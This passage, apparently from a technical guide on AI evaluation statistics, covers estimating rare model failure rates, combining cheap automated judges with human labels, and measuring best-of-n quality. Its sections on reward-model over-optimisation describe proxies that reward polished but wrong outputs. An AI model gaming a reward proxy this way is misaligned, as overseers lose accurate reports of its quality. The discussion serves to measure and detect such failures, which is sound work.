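These predictions depend mostly on the prompts with no observed failures. After 100 runs without a failure, a prompt's failure probability could easily be zero, 1 in 100,000 or 1 in 1,000. Its chance of failing at least once in the next 1,000 runs would be zero, 1% or 63%, respectively. The simpler method in Feng and colleagues' comparison did so badly because it assumed that none of these prompts could ever fail. The Beta model instead assumes that the pattern among prompts that did fail continues down to probabilities too small to measure.

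That assumption can also fail in the other direction. Suppose 40% of prompts have no failures after 100 runs, and α is 0.3. The power law predicts that only 5% will still have none after 100,000 runs. But if the model always refuses 30% of the prompts, the share can never fall below 30%. Feng and colleagues describe a version of the statistical model with a separate group of prompts whose failure probability is exactly zero, but 100 runs per prompt may be too few to show how large that group is.

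*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) also found evidence against a fixed power law. The exponent rises with the number of attempts, and a log-normal distribution, in which the logarithm of p follows a bell curve, extrapolates better than the Beta model. When results from 100 attempts were used to predict results for up to 10,000, the log-normal estimate of the share of prompts without a failure was typically off by a factor of about 1.2. The Beta estimate was typically off by a factor of 1.7 for one of the two language models tested and 1.9 for the other. With a finite set of prompts, the curve eventually falls exponentially, at a rate set by the most resistant prompt.

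These are mostly predictions of what an automatic judge will flag. Biroli had a person check a sample of one AI model's responses without seeing the judge's verdicts, and the person found only 14% of the responses flagged by the main judge harmful. The log-normal model still did better with a stricter judge, but neither statistical model can estimate the rate of real harm from a judge's verdicts.

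### New prompts or deeper runs

How to divide a budget depends on what the testers want to know. To estimate the overall failure rate, they should run each prompt once if new prompts are free. If a new prompt costs c times as much as generating and labelling one more output, the formula from Zhou and colleagues gives the best number of runs per prompt as

k = √[c × (1 − ρ)/ρ]

If a prompt costs four times as much as an output, the best number of runs per prompt is six when the correlation is 0.1 and between one and two when it is 0.6.

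Estimating α takes a few more runs per prompt, because testers need to see how failure probabilities differ between prompts. In a simulation with 10,000 total runs, Feng and colleagues estimated α most precisely with about ten runs on each of 1,000 prompts.

To predict the share of prompts that fail within k attempts, Kazdan and colleagues show that the ideal number of runs for a prompt is proportional to

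√[p × (1 − p)^(2k − 1)]

which is largest when p is 1/(2k). For 1,000 attempts, the prompts that deserve the most runs are those that fail about once in 2,000. Nobody knows p in advance, so Kazdan and colleagues always give the next run to a prompt with the fewest failures so far, choosing the one with the fewest runs if there is a tie. This did well in simulations with a few very resistant prompts, though on real data they found it hard to separate the benefit of this rule from that of the better fit. If some prompts can never fail, the rule will eventually spend the whole remaining budget on them.

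Broadwater and Broadwater tried to predict which of the prompts that passed five runs would fail in the separate batch of 150. For Qwen, 790 of 4,923 such prompts (16.0%) later failed, and for Gemma, 214 of 5,610 (3.8%) did. They trained a classifier on the five-run results, using the wording and meaning of each prompt, and scored only prompts from groups left out of its training. The 10% of prompts it rated riskiest contained 25.4% of the later failures for Qwen and 18.7% for Gemma, compared with about 10% for a random selection of the same size. Ranking prompts by their similarity to ones that had already failed did nearly as well, with 24.0% and 16.8%. A second benchmark had too few later failures to support firm conclusions.

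The judge's errors could affect this result too. If it wrongly flagged one harmless response in 1,000, 14% of prompts that never produce a harmful response would still get at least one flag in 150 runs, close to the 16.0% observed for Qwen. One author labelled 200 responses and agreed with the judge on 80% of them, but this sample is too small to measure such a low false-positive rate. So the classifier may partly be predicting which prompts trigger false alarms. People should label the flagged responses before anyone counts these prompts as failures.

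Even with the ranking, deeper runs find few failing prompts for the number of runs they take. Running the top 10% of Qwen's prompts 150 times each takes about 74,000 runs and finds 201 failing prompts, or one per 370 runs. A random 10% would yield about one per 930. But the original five-run pass found one per 37 runs, so testing new prompts of the same kind that way would find about ten times as many failing prompts per run as rerunning the top-ranked old ones. For Gemma, the figures are one per 340 runs for the first pass and one per 2,100 for the ranked prompts. Deeper runs make sense when suitable prompts are scarce, or when testers want the failures that five runs usually miss.

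## Using a cheap judge to decide which outputs people label

In the running example, a team can spend its 1,000 labels on flagged outputs, which finds many failures, or on random outputs, which gives an unbiased estimate of the failure rate. It can do better than either by combining the judge's scores with the labels, but how much better depends heavily on how it combines them.

### Correcting the judge's count

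The cheapest way to estimate the failure rate is to count the judge's flags, without any human labels. For our judge, this gives an estimate of 1%, ten times the true rate, even though the judge agrees with people on 99.06% of outputs. High agreement therefore doesn't guarantee an accurate estimate. Arawjo found something similar when running statistical tests on raw judge scores. For many measures of agreement on numeric scores, the risk of a false finding was highest where agreement was "almost perfect".

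If a judge has sensitivity s and false-positive rate f, the share of outputs it flags is on average

Q = s × P + f × (1 − P)

When P is tiny, false positives distort the estimate far more than missed cases do. Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues (2026) describe how Pinterest estimates the share of views that go to content breaking its rules in *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling*. They point out that at a true rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false. Missing a tenth of the violations lowers the estimate by only a tenth.

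Solving for P gives the Rogan–Gladen correction, which dates from 1978 and comes from medical screening:

P = (Q − f)/(s − f)

With the judge's exact error rates, this gives (1% − 0.921%)/(80% − 0.921%), or 0.1%, which is the true failure rate. But the team has to estimate f from labels, and a small error in f changes the result a lot. If the team estimates f at 0.82%, the corrected failure rate is 0.23%, and if it estimates f at 1.02%, the corrected rate is negative. With 1,000 labelled harmless outputs, the standard error is 0.30 percentage points for f and about 0.38 points for the corrected rate. Labelling 1,000 random outputs and ignoring the judge gives a standard error of 0.10 points. The correction would need about 58,000 labels to cut its standard error to half the true failure rate, while random labelling would need about 4,000.

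Other methods based on the same equation have the same weakness when failures are rare. *Noisy but Valid* (2026) tests whether a failure rate is below a limit A by converting A into a limit on the flag rate, f + (s − f) × A, with s and f estimated from a small labelled set. For our judge, a 0.2% limit on failures becomes a 1.08% limit on flags. The actual flag rate is 1.00%, so the result depends on a gap of 0.08 percentage points, which is far smaller than the likely error in f.

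*Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (2026) instead uses constrained maximum likelihood to estimate the failure rate and the judge's error rates together. It uses a small set of outputs labeled by both people and the judge, and a much larger set labeled only by the judge. Constraints on the error rates can make up for missing labels, but they would have to be very tight here. If the team knew that the sensitivity was 80% and that f was between 0.90% and 0.95%, it could narrow the failure rate to between 0.06% and 0.13%. Experience with earlier models might justify such limits, provided the judge wrongly flags the new model's harmless outputs about as often as it did theirs.

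### Prediction-powered inference

A safer approach starts from random labels and uses the judge only to reduce noise. Suppose people label n random outputs, and the judge scores those and u others. Let F be the human verdict and J the judge's, each 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise. *Prediction-powered inference* estimates the failure rate as

P̂ = (average of F − λJ over the n labelled outputs) + λ × (average of J over the u unlabelled outputs)

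The number λ sets how much weight the judge gets. For any fixed λ, the two terms containing J cancel on average, so the estimate is unbiased however bad the judge is. The judge helps because a labelled sample with unusually many flags probably also has unusually many failures, and the formula adjusts for that.

With the best λ, the variance is

Var(P̂) = [P(1 − P)/n] × [1 − c² × u/(n + u)]

where c is the correlation between the judge's verdicts and the human ones. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, apply this method to comparisons of machine-translation systems. When u is much larger than n, they show, the share of human labels saved is about c², where c is now the correlation between human and automatic score differences. Because the correlation is squared, even a metric that tends to disagree with people can save labels.

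In the running example, c is only 0.25, so prediction-powered inference cuts the variance by about 6%. The standard error falls from 0.100 to 0.097 percentage points, as if the team had labelled 67 more outputs.

That is a small benefit from such an accurate judge. When failures and flags are both rare, the squared correlation, c², is roughly the judge's sensitivity times its precision (the share of its flags that are correct). Here that is 0.8 × 0.08, or about 0.06. As a rule of thumb, Arawjo suggests a judge is worthwhile when c² is at least 0.4, and too poor to use when it is below 0.2. To reach 0.4 with the same sensitivity, our judge could raise only about 80 false alarms in 100,000 outputs, instead of 920.

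The best λ here is about 0.08, because only 8% of flags are real failures. Setting λ to 1, which counts every flag as a real failure, would raise the standard error to 0.31 points, three times what the team would get by ignoring the judge. Teams normally estimate λ from the labelled data. If the sample contains no failures, as often happens here, the estimated λ is zero and the judge has no effect on the estimate.

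### Splitting the labels between flagged and unflagged outputs

The same judge is far more useful for choosing which outputs people read. In *stratified labelling*, the team divides the outputs into groups, labels a random sample from each, and weights the results by group size:

P̂ = Σ W_h × P̂_h

Var(P̂) = Σ W_h² × P_h(1 − P_h)/n_h

Here W_h is group h's share of all outputs, P_h is its failure rate and n_h is the number of labels it gets. The flagged group has 1% of the outputs and an 8% failure rate. The unflagged group has 99% of the outputs and a 0.02% failure rate.

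If the team splits its labels in proportion to group size, with 10 on flagged outputs and 990 on unflagged ones, the standard error is 0.097 points, the same as with prediction-powered inference. The statistician Jerzy Neyman showed that the variance is lowest when each group's labels are proportional to

W_h × √[P_h(1 − P_h)]

This quantity is 0.0027 for the flagged group and 0.0141 for the unflagged one, so the best split is about 162 labels for flagged outputs and 838 for unflagged ones. The standard error falls to 0.053 percentage points, which would take about 3,500 random labels to match. People also find about 13 failures instead of one.

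| Flagged and unflagged labels | Standard error (percentage points) | Failures found, on average | 95% upper bound on missed failures, if the unflagged labels show none (share of all outputs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 and 990 | 0.097 | 1 | 0.30% |
| 162 and 838 | 0.053 | 13 | 0.35% |
| 500 and 500 | 0.064 | 40 | 0.59% |
| 900 and 100 | 0.141 | 72 | 2.9% |
| 1,000 and 0 | No estimate | 80 | No bound |

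The Neyman split depends on the failure rate in each group, which the team doesn't know but can estimate from a small pilot. A moderately wrong estimate loses little precision. An even split raises the standard error only to 0.064 points and triples the number of failures found, so a team that also wants examples to study may prefer it.

These standard errors are for the failure rate among the 100,000 outputs in hand. The choice of prompts adds uncertainty when estimating the rate for new prompts. If runs of the same prompt have a correlation of 0.1, the standard error for that rate is about 0.062 points with the Neyman split.

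### The failures the judge misses

Most of the remaining uncertainty comes from the unflagged outputs. There is an 84% chance that none of the 838 unflagged outputs the team labels is a failure. In that case, the team can say with 95% confidence that at most 0.36% of unflagged outputs are failures. That is about 350 outputs, or 0.35% of the pool, whereas the true number is 20. If the team had instead labeled 1,000 outputs at random and found no failures, it could have bounded the failure rate of the whole pool at 0.30%.

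Screening therefore finds failures with few labels, but bounding how many it misses still takes many. Showing that fewer than 1 in 10,000 unflagged outputs are failures takes 29,956 labels with no failures among them, as many as it would take without a judge. A team could avoid this by assuming a minimum sensitivity, the share of failures the judge catches. If the judge catches at least half of all failures, it can't have missed more than it caught. But measuring sensitivity directly requires a representative sample of this model's failures, including those the judge misses, and the team doesn't have one. The judge's sensitivity to old or deliberately planted failures may not predict its sensitivity to new ones.

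The estimate is also skewed. In the 84% of studies where people find no failures among the unflagged outputs they label, it is about 0.08%, and the textbook formula gives a standard error of about 0.02 percentage points instead of 0.05. In most of the others, people find one unflagged failure, which represents 118 outputs and raises the estimate to about 0.20%. It is safer to compute an exact upper limit for each group, flagged and unflagged, and add the two. With 13 failures among the flagged labels, none among the unflagged ones and a 2.5% chance of error for each limit, the total is about 0.57%.

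With weights this large, human mistakes matter too. If people wrongly call one harmless output in 1,000 a failure, they will on average add about 100 false failures to the estimate for the pool, doubling it. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) notes that when human labels contain errors, a judge's apparent sensitivity and false-positive rate measure its agreement with the annotator, which may differ from its accuracy. The paper gives a correction for when human error rates are known and people and the judge make mistakes independently. That independence is doubtful for borderline outputs, which may confuse both. A simpler precaution is to have a second person check every reported failure, since there will be only a dozen or so.

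A second judge can also help, even if 99% of its flags are false alarms. Suppose it flags another 1,000 outputs and only 10 are failures, but those 10 are half of the failures the first judge missed. With three groups and a Neyman split, the standard error falls from 0.053 to 0.043 points, which cuts the variance by about a third.

*Calibrate, Don't Curate* (Li, 2026) found a similar benefit from weak judges in tests where judges chose the better of two responses. On RewardBench 2, a benchmark for reward models, combining all 174 judges gave better probability estimates than using the five most accurate, with an average log loss of 0.006 against 0.013. But Li used half of the benchmark's 1,865 labelled pairs to learn how to combine the judges. A random sample of 1,000 outputs with only one failure has too few failures to do this.

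### Giving each output its own chance of a label

Many judges give a graded score, and a team can use it to set a separate labelling probability for each output. Suppose there are N outputs and each of n draws picks output i with probability q_i. The *Hansen–Hurwitz* estimator is

P̂ = (1/n) × Σ F_i/(N × q_i)

with the sum taken over the draws. A failure that had a small chance of selection counts for more, which keeps the estimate unbiased. If nobody labels an output twice, the team can use the *Horvitz–Thompson* estimator instead, which divides each verdict by π_i, the output's chance of entering the sample:

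P̂ = (1/N) × Σ F_i/π_i

Let p_i be the probability that output i is a failure, given its score. The variance of the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator is then about

(1/n) × [(1/N²) × Σ p_i/q_i − P²]

with the sum now over all N outputs. It is smallest when q_i is proportional to the square root of p_i. In the running example, flagged outputs are about 400 times as likely to be failures as unflagged ones, so each should have about 20 times the chance of a label. This is almost the same as the Neyman split.

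If the team labels outputs in direct proportion to their risk, its estimate of the failure rate will be no more precise than with random labelling, even though it would put about 800 labels on flagged outputs and find 64 failures. This is because p_i/q_i is then the same for every output, which makes the variance P(1 − P)/n, the same as for random labelling.

Pinterest's system samples content with probability proportional to its views times (score^γ + ε), where the score comes from a model that predicts violations. The small constant ε gives every item some chance of selection, and items without a score get a typical one. Dobi and colleagues tested different values of γ on 300,000 simulated items with a 0.5% violation rate, using 10,000 labels. Raising γ from 0 to 1 made the confidence interval 46% narrower, and raising it to 2 narrowed the interval by about another 15%. At 4, the interval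 was 2.9 times as wide as at 1, and the effective sample size was about 1% of the number of labels. When they made the scores less accurate, the estimate stayed unbiased but the interval widened by up to 63%.

In three policy areas on Pinterest, using the risk score made rule-breaking items 6 to 11 times as common in the sample. A language model does most of the labelling and people check a random subsample, so the model's errors still affect the estimates. Pinterest applies the Rogan–Gladen correction when the false-positive rate reaches about a tenth of the measured rate, or when the model's disagreement with people could be mistaken for a real trend.

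*Active testing* also uses a model to choose labels, in this case a surrogate that predicts where the tested model is likely to go wrong. *Scaling Up Active Testing to Large Language Models* (Berrada, Kossen et al., 2025) greatly reduced the computation this takes. Its surrogate learns from examples in its prompt, needs no updating as new labels arrive, and can be smaller than the tested model. The method could choose good items without first running the tested model on them, and it estimated performance more accurately, with less data, than current standard practice. Rare failures are harder, because a surrogate may assign an unfamiliar failure a probability near zero. If someone does label that failure, its huge weight will dominate the estimate.

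### Dividing money between the judge and the labels

So far the judge's scores have been free. Landesberg and Narayan work out how to divide a budget when they aren't. In Causal Judge Evaluation, they use the labelled outputs to fit a curve that converts each judge score into an expected oracle score. They then average the converted scores over all outputs and add the average error that remains on the labelled ones. With n judged outputs and m labels, the variance is approximately

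A/n + B/m

The first term comes from the choice of outputs and the second from uncertainty about the curve. For a fixed budget, the variance is lowest when

m/n = √[(B/A) × (cost of a judge score/cost of a label)]

At this point, the labels' share of the spending equals the curve's share of the variance. With 1,000 prompts and 50 labels, the curve caused about 90% of the variance, but the labels were 44% of the cost. According to the formula, the best share of outputs to label was about 17%, but they labelled only 5%. For the same money, they could have used about 490 prompts and 83 labels and cut the variance by about a quarter.

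Those figures are for average response quality. In the running example, at the same prices and with outputs chosen at random for labeling, the best share of judge-scored outputs to label is about 97%. The judge isn't worth paying for if the team has to label nearly every output it scores. If a label costs 1,000 times as much as a judge score, the best share falls to about 12%.

The curve also depends on the mix of outputs used to fit it. Suppose a team fits it to 500 known failures and 500 harmless outputs. Our judge would flag 400 of the failures and about five of the harmless outputs, so the team would conclude that 99% of flagged outputs and 17% of unflagged ones are failures. Applying those rates to the full pool gives an estimated failure rate of 17.6%, when the true rate is 0.1%. Weighting each calibration output by the inverse of its probability of being labelled corrects this, if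 the team knows those probabilities.

Landesberg and Narayan found the same effect in data where about half the cases were positive. When only 30% of the calibration set was positive, their method's estimate was too low by 0.14, while the Rogan–Gladen correction stayed within 0.007 of the true value. When the calibration set had the same share of positives as the data, their method's confidence intervals were a ninth as wide as Rogan–Gladen's.

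A calibration curve fitted to one model may also fail on another. The recommended check is to collect 50 to 200 new labels for each model. This check caught a deliberately unhelpful model that the calibrated judge had overrated by 0.31 on a scale from 0 to 1. But 200 labels are far too few for rare failures. Even if people label 200 unflagged outputs and find no failures, 1.5% of unflagged outputs could still be failures.

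### Controlling the tail mean

A team may care less about the failure rate than about how bad the worst outputs are. With n random labels, the natural estimate of the tail mean for the worst share a is the average of the worst a × n losses. Its standard error is about

s/(a × √n)

where s is the standard deviation of the losses after raising every loss below the threshold up to the threshold. With 1,000 random labels from the running example, the standard error for the worst 1% is 0.1, as large as the tail mean itself.

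Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Conformal Tail Risk Control for Large Language Model Alignment*, use this estimate to choose a cutoff for a cheap judge. For each calibration prompt, they generate a set of candidate responses and get a human score for every one. They then find the worst (highest) human score among the responses that would pass each possible cutoff. This score never falls as the cutoff becomes more permissive. They compute an upper confidence limit on its tail mean and choose the most permissive cutoff for which the limit stays below a target at that cutoff and every stricter one. In use, the system generates responses until one passes.

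With enough calibration prompts, the chosen cutoff keeps the tail mean below the target with the stated confidence, however inaccurate the judge is. A less accurate judge makes the system reject more responses. The guarantee applies only to prompts like the ones used for calibration.

The experiments used 10,000 prompts and Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta. Detoxify, an automatic toxicity detector, stood in for human labelers, and a version of Detoxify retrained on biased data served as the judge. The method kept the tail mean below its targets for the worst 50%, 25% and 10% of prompts, and it needed fewer generated responses when the judge agreed more closely with the original Detoxify.

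These tests used no human labels, and the method would be expensive if it needed them. Calibration used 6,000 prompts with up to 32 responses each, which could require up to 192,000 labels. The worst 10% of those prompts is 600, enough for a reasonable average, but the worst 0.1% would be six, which is too few.

Prediction-powered inference can in principle reduce the labels needed to estimate quantiles, but the calculation is awkward because the share of outputs above a threshold changes in jumps as the threshold moves. *On prediction-powered inference for quantile regression via convolution smoothing* (Takeishi, Ding and He, 2026) smooths out these jumps, which makes the estimate easier to compute and corrects intervals that were too wide. At extreme quantiles, the gain is still limited by how well the judge predicts which outputs exceed the threshold, and only one output in 1,000 exceeds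 the 99.9th percentile.

### When the labels weren't chosen at random

The weighting methods above require the team to know each output's chance of getting a label, and often it doesn't. For example, a company may have labels only for conversations that users reported or that an employee found worrying, and it can't tell how likely a similar conversation was to go unread. Statisticians call labels like these *selective labels*.

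More data of the same kind may not help. Mansouri (2026), in *Hidden Tails*, imagines a population in which a quarter of cases have labels, half of them 0 and half 1. One predictor always answers 0 and another always answers 1, so they make the same number of mistakes on the labelled cases. If all the hidden labels are 0, the tail mean for the worst half of cases is 0.25 for the first predictor and 1 for the second. If the hidden labels are all 1, these figures swap, even though the recorded data are the same.

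To get any further, the analyst has to limit how different the hidden cases can be. Mansouri uses a number Γ of at least 1. Among cases with the same recorded features, the odds of a failure in a hidden case must be between 1/Γ and Γ times the odds in a labelled one. If labelled cases fail with probability p, hidden ones then fail with a probability between

p/[p + Γ(1 − p)] and Γp/[1 − p + Γp]

The tail mean can be written as

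T(a) = min over t of {t + E[max(L − t, 0)]/a}

Mansouri calculates the upper bound by giving the worse outcome its highest allowed probability in every hidden case, and the lower bound by giving it its lowest allowed probability. Every value between the two bounds is consistent with the data, so only more information or a stronger assumption can narrow the range.

For example, suppose reviewers have read 1,000 of 10,000 similar outputs and found 20 failures. This example ignores sampling error and gives each failure a loss of 1. If the unread outputs fail at the same rate, the tail mean for the worst 10% is 0.2. With Γ at 3, the failure rate among unread outputs could be anywhere from 0.7% to 5.8%, and the tail mean could range from 0.08 to 0.54.

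The answer depends heavily on Γ, which can't be estimated from the labelled data. Mansouri tested the method on loans with known repayments, hiding about 55% of the outcomes in a way that corresponded to a Γ of 3. With the right Γ and an allowance for sampling error, the intervals contained the true tail mean in at least 19 of 20 trials for each predictor. Without that allowance, they contained it in only 11 to 14. With Γ set to 1, all 120 comparisons between predictors produced a winner, and 16 of those winners were wrong.

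These were loan data, and rare AI failures pose two further difficulties. First, the method requires every kind of case to have some chance of being labelled, so it can't bound the failures among unflagged outputs if people read only flagged ones. Second, if the failure rate among labelled cases of some kind is exactly zero, the method implies that the hidden rate is also zero for any finite Γ. A team that finds no failures in 1,000 labels should therefore allow for a labelled rate of up to 0.3%, and so a hidden rate of up to 0.9% if Γ is 3.

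Mansouri also shows which hidden labels to recover first. For a fixed predictor and loss threshold, the best order ranks cases by the width of the allowed range for their failure probability, multiplied by the difference in excess loss between the two possible outcomes and divided by the cost of the label. On the loan data, recovering about 16% of the hidden labels in this order removed a median of 61% of the ambiguity, compared with 16% for random recovery. When p is small, the width is roughly (Γ − 1/Γ) × p, so the ranking favours kinds of output with known failures and puts last any kind where nobody has found one. A team worried about unfamiliar failures should keep some labels for outputs drawn at random from the whole pool.

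## Measuring the true quality of the outputs a reward model ranks highest

With best-of-n, users see only the response with the highest proxy score. To find out how good these responses are, people have to label outputs from the top of the proxy's ranking. A random sample contains few such outputs, just as it contains few rare failures.

### Selecting the errors along with the quality

Best-of-n favours responses that the proxy overrates, and the effect can be large. Suppose the proxy score is the sum of true quality and an independent error, each with a standard normal distribution. The best of 64 responses then has an average proxy score of about 3.3, half of which is error. The proxy therefore overrates the selected response by an average of about 1.7 standard deviations of true quality, even though its errors average zero over all outputs.

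Let u be an output's position in the proxy's ranking, from 0 for the lowest to 1 for the highest, and let g(u) be the average true score at that position. All n responses fall below u with probability u^n, so the winner's position has density n × u^(n − 1), and the true value of best-of-n is

V(n) = ∫ g(u) × n × u^(n − 1) du

with the integral running from 0 to 1. Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, use this identity to study when a larger n stops helping. At n = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1% of the ranking and 95% come from the top 4.6%. The formula also shows that only the order of the scores matters. Rescaling them can make a proxy look better calibrated without changing a single winner.

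### Estimating best-of-n from a ranked pool

The obvious way to estimate V(n) is to run best-of-n many times, label each winner and average the labels. If people have already labelled a whole pool of N responses to one prompt, there is a better way. Rank the pool by proxy score, from 1 for the lowest to N for the highest, and consider every possible set of n responses. There are C(N, n) of these sets. The response with rank i wins whenever the other n − 1 members all rank below it, which happens in C(i − 1, n − 1) of them. Averaging the winner's true score over all the sets gives

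V̂(n) = Σ R_i × C(i − 1, n − 1)/C(N, n)

where R_i is the true score of the response with rank i and the sum runs from i = n to N. With four responses and n = 2, the weights from lowest to highest are 0, 1/6, 1/3 and 1/2.

The estimate is unbiased because any n responses from the pool are n independent draws from the model, as in a fresh run of best-of-n. OpenAI, which used this estimator on its web-browsing model WebGPT, notes in an explainer that the same labels give an estimate for every n up to N. For many prompts, one applies the formula to each and averages the results.

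Tied scores require a small change to the weights, which matters for judges that use only a few distinct scores. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) shows that if E responses score at or below some value and L score strictly below it, that value is the highest score in C(E, n) − C(L, n) of the sets of n responses. The responses tied at that value share this weight equally.

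### What 1,000 random labels are worth

The estimator uses every label, but it gives most of them almost no weight. In a large pool, the weight at position u is about (n/N) × u^(n − 1). The effective sample size of a weighted average is one divided by the sum of the squared weights, if the weights add up to 1 and the true scores vary about equally at every rank. Here that comes to

N × (2n − 1)/n²

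or roughly 2N/n when n is large. At n = 64, 1,000 random labels are worth only about 31.

| n | Effective labels from 1,000 random ones | Share of the ranking that holds 95% of the weight | Outputs needed for 1,000 separate winners |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 95% | 1,000 |
| 4 | 438 | 53% | 4,000 |
| 16 | 121 | 17% | 16,000 |
| 64 | 31 | 4.6% | 64,000 |
| 256 | 8 | 1.2% | 256,000 |

Reusing old labels has the same limit. Suppose a team has one labelled response from the ordinary model for each of 1,000 prompts, and wants to know how well best-of-64 would have done. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* shows how to reweight those labels. The team generates extra unlabelled responses to each prompt, estimates how often the labelled response would have beaten a random 63 of them, and multiplies that share by 64. The result is an unbiased weight between 0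 and 64 for each label. But most of the labelled responses would rarely have won, so with these weights alone the 1,000 labels are still worth about 31, however many extra responses the team generates.

### Labelling the likely winners

The remedy is to generate and rank many outputs without labels, then draw the ones to label with probability proportional to their weights. This is the same as running best-of-n on n random outputs from the pool and labelling the top-ranked one. An unweighted average of the labels then estimates V(n).

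Suppose a reward model has scored all 100,000 outputs in the running example, where each of 1,000 prompts has 100 responses. To measure best-of-64 with one label per prompt, the team gives the top-ranked response a 64% chance of being labelled, the second a 23% chance and the third an 8% chance. This gives 1,000 effective labels instead of about 31. A team that wants to measure best-of-n for several values of n can sample from a mixture of the weights for those values, then correct the estimates with inverse-probability weighting.

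The size of the pool also limits how precisely we can estimate quality for a single prompt. In a pool of 1,000 responses, the top 46 carry 95% of the weight in the average, so labelling the other 954 would add little. But even a fully labelled pool is only about as informative as 31 independent winners, and improving on that requires generating more responses.

This approach spends less on labels and more on generating and scoring outputs. Scoring 64,000 outputs costs as much as 64 labels if a label costs 1,000 times as much as a score, but as much as 4,000 labels if a label costs only 16 times as much. In the second case, the only option may be to use a smaller n or fewer prompts.

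When the labelled winners are independent, the label counts for random sampling apply to them. A team needs about 1,100 labelled winners at each of two values of n to have an 80% chance of detecting a six-point drop in accuracy between them, if accuracy is close to 50% and the two sets use different prompts.

### Gold reward models in place of people

*Over-optimisation* happens when selecting or training too hard for a proxy score makes true quality worse. Researchers had often seen it, but the cost of human preference data had kept them from measuring it carefully, according to *Scaling laws for reward model overoptimization* (2022). Gao, Schulman and Hilton replaced the people with a fixed "gold" reward model. They trained proxy reward models on its labels, optimised against each proxy using either best-of-n or reinforcement learning (further training that rewards the model for high scores),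 and treated the gold model's scores as the true quality. The gold score followed a different curve for each method, and the coefficients of both curves changed smoothly with the size of the proxy.

The amount of optimisation in such experiments is usually measured by the KL divergence, which says how far selection has moved the distribution of outputs. For best-of-n it is

ln n − (n − 1)/n

if there are no ties. That is 3.2 at n = 64. OpenAI reports that reinforcement learning typically reached about 10 before true quality began to fall, and best-of-n would need an n of around 60,000 to get that far. A best-of-n study at ordinary values of n therefore covers only the mild end of what training can do.

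Using a gold model makes labels almost free, but the experiment can then show only when the proxy diverges from the gold model, not when either diverges from people's judgments. The gold model also overrates some outputs. If it shares a weakness with the proxy, such as scoring confident but unsupported detail too highly, its score can keep rising while people would say the answers are getting worse. A single fixed model also gives the proxy more consistent preferences to learn than people would, because people disagree with one another.

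Researchers still use gold models in 2026. *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (2026) compares three reward models on 1,000 prompts, with n up to 405. A standard reward model gave its winners higher scores than the other two gave theirs, and the gold model scored the standard model's winners lowest. This is strong evidence that proxy scores can't rank reward models, but it doesn't show how people would have ranked them.

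Wang, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Rent-Seeking Language Models*, took more care to check their gold scores. They averaged two gold models, which had a correlation of 0.925, and compared the scores with those of AI judges from other model families, which agreed on 85% to 87% of pairs. They then ran best-of-n with 256 responses to each of 1,000 prompts. The 0.925 correlation is for ordinary outputs and may not hold for best-of-256 winners, which may be less typical. Both gold models also belong to the same Skywork series, so some of their agreement may come from shared errors. A few hundred human labels on the winners at the largest n would directly test whether the gold scores are accurate for those outputs.

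A strong language model can also serve as the oracle. In *Establishing Reliability Metrics for Reward Models in Large Language Models*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4 score all 256 responses to each of 100 prompts for a total of $199.30, or less than a cent per label. A person spending one minute on each of the 25,600 responses would need more than ten weeks of full-time work.

They found best-of-n curves unstable because each point depends on a single chosen response. They proposed instead dividing the average oracle score of the top share of responses by the average for all responses. A value of 1 means the reward model does no better than chance. This measure is steadier mainly when it includes less extreme responses than best-of-n does. Averaging the top 3% of a pool uses about as many effective labels as estimating best-of-64 from it.

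### Why agreement over all outputs can miss the top

The usual way to check a reward model is to measure how often it ranks pairs of responses correctly. This average says little about the very top. Suppose two reward models are equally good on the lowest 99.9% of their rankings and differ only in the top 0.1%. If true scores run from 0 to 1, the average true score at each rank differs by at most 0.001 overall, too little for any normal test to notice. Gui and colleagues prove that the difference in V(n) can be as large as

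1 − (1 − d)^n

where d is the share of the ranking on which the models differ. With d at 0.1%, that is 6% at n = 64 and 63% at n = 1,000.

The true quality of the top-ranked outputs depends on how the proxy's errors are distributed. Gui and colleagues analyse the case where true scores have an upper limit and the errors are independent of them. With normal errors, very large errors are so rare that an extreme score is good evidence of quality, and V(n) keeps rising towards the best possible score as n grows. With Laplace errors, whose tails fall off exponentially, V(n) levels off. With heavy-tailed errors, huge errors are less rare and usually account for the extreme scores, so V(n) eventually loses any early gain and returns to the average for a random response.

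The proxy's errors can also be larger for bad outputs than for good ones. In that case, even normally distributed errors can make best-of-n worse than picking at random. In one such simulation, the proxy ranked 82.8% of pairs correctly, but the true value of the selected output peaked at n = 32 and had fallen by 0.6 standard deviations by n = 512.

A pool of labelled outputs can't rule out a later fall in true quality, because even a very rare source of heavy-tailed errors will dominate at some larger n. Gui and colleagues therefore advise against extending a rising curve beyond the size of the pool.

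### How often the top goes wrong in practice

The researchers found few such failures in real reward models. In one experiment, four reward models scored 256 answers to each of 500 competition maths problems and 1,319 school-level ones. When the reward models saw both question and answer, none of the eight accuracy curves fell by a statistically clear amount. One model failed when it saw only the answers to the competition problems. Its accuracy peaked at n = 4 and was 6 percentage points lower by n = 256. The failure disappeared when the researchers put a placeholder where the question had been, so the unusual input format may have caused it.

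They also used public data with 32 responses per prompt on five tasks, scored by 13 reward models. In six of the 65 combinations of task and reward model, the top four responses were correct less often than the average response. All six were on MBPP+, a set of programming problems. For two of the reward models, choosing the highest-scoring of 32 programs instead of a random one lowered accuracy by about 17 percentage points. The highly ranked wrong programs tended to look polished, in that they were about 13% longer than other wrong programs and more likely to have valid syntax and a description of what the function did.

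But an ordinary accuracy check would have caught these cases too. The six reward models ranked only 39% to 54% of pairs correctly on MBPP+, which is about chance or worse. Gui and colleagues used half of the data to decide whether to limit n, and the other half to see whether the limit helped. They then compared two ways of predicting where it would help, using the standard measure, AUC. This is the chance that a case where the limit helped gets a higher risk rating than one where it didn't. AUC was 0.983 for the average quality of the top four responses and 0.972 for overall ranking accuracy, a difference well within the margin of error.

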